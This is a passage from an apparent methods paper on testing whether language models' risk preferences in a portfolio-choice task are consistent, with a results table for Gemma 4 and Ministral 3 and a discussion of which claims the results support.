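People remember earlier questions, which makes repeated tests harder to interpret. Someone who recognises a reworded question may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they assume the observer wasn't satisfied. Gu and colleagues found that a language model often tried to stay consistent with its earlier answers in a conversation, so they recommend starting a new session for each question. An observer can't reset a person's memory, but can wait a few weeks between versions and ask about other things in the meantime. Giving each wording to a different group avoids this problem, but only shows how wording affects people on average.

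Swapping the order of options works well with people, particularly if the observer does it from the start. Adding an irrelevant option is riskier, because a person may wonder why it is there and realise they are being tested. Testing for consistent rankings is practical with a few items, but comparing 50 items in pairs takes 1,225 choices, and a bored person will start to answer carelessly. Observing people in a new setting may be the best check, since they are less likely to connect it with the original one.

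An observer can't fine-tune a person to have a preference, but can assign one and reward the person for acting on it, as the flight-booking game did. This tests the calculation, but not whether people's own preferences have the form the calculation assumes. The observer also can't read scores from a person, although decision times give some idea of how strong a preference is.

We shouldn't require perfect consistency of people or of the models that stand in for them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) argues that the test for such a model is whether it is more inconsistent than the people it replaces. Consistency also isn't enough, because a model can consistently assign values that no person would accept.

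### What a set of results allows an observer to claim

Two of the models in the portfolio experiment show how to weigh mixed results.

| Check | Gemma 4 (31B) | Ministral 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* in the original wording | 0.0045 | 0.0114 |
| *ρ* in the two new wordings | 0.0044 and 0.0050 | 0.0043 and 0.0043 |
| Risk-return choices decided by position | 4% | 9% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.12 | 0.82 |
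| Transitivity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| New setting | Not tested | Not tested |
| Comparison with what the model says | Not tested | Not tested |
| Planted preference | Tested only on another model | Tested only on another model |

An observer may claim that both models prefer less risk for the same return when they must choose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter. Both models leaned this way in every wording of the question, their rankings were consistent, and few of their choices depended on the order in which the portfolios were listed.

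For Gemma 4, the observer may also put *ρ* between about 0.004 and 0.005 in this task. That range doesn't apply to menus with a third option, because adding one strongly affected the model's odds. The observer shouldn't give a single figure for Ministral or call it the more cautious model, because its estimate was two and a half times as high as Gemma 4's in the original wording but slightly lower in the other two.

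These results don't show that either model is cautious in general, or that it would invest a client's money the same way. The prompt asked which portfolio the model preferred, so the model may have answered as a typical careful investor would. If it were told to invest for somebody else, its choice might also reflect deference, and these checks don't rule that out. The checks also can't determine, with any amount of data, whether a consistent chooser takes what it likes best or what it likes least.

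The observer could test a broader claim about Gemma 4 by using its estimated *ρ* to predict what it would do when a user says only "Invest my savings" and it has time to reason and funds it hasn't seen before. If these predictions were clearly more accurate than ones that assume no risk aversion, the observer could say that the preference extends to investing on a user's behalf. Otherwise, the claim would have to stay limited to one-letter choices between portfolios.
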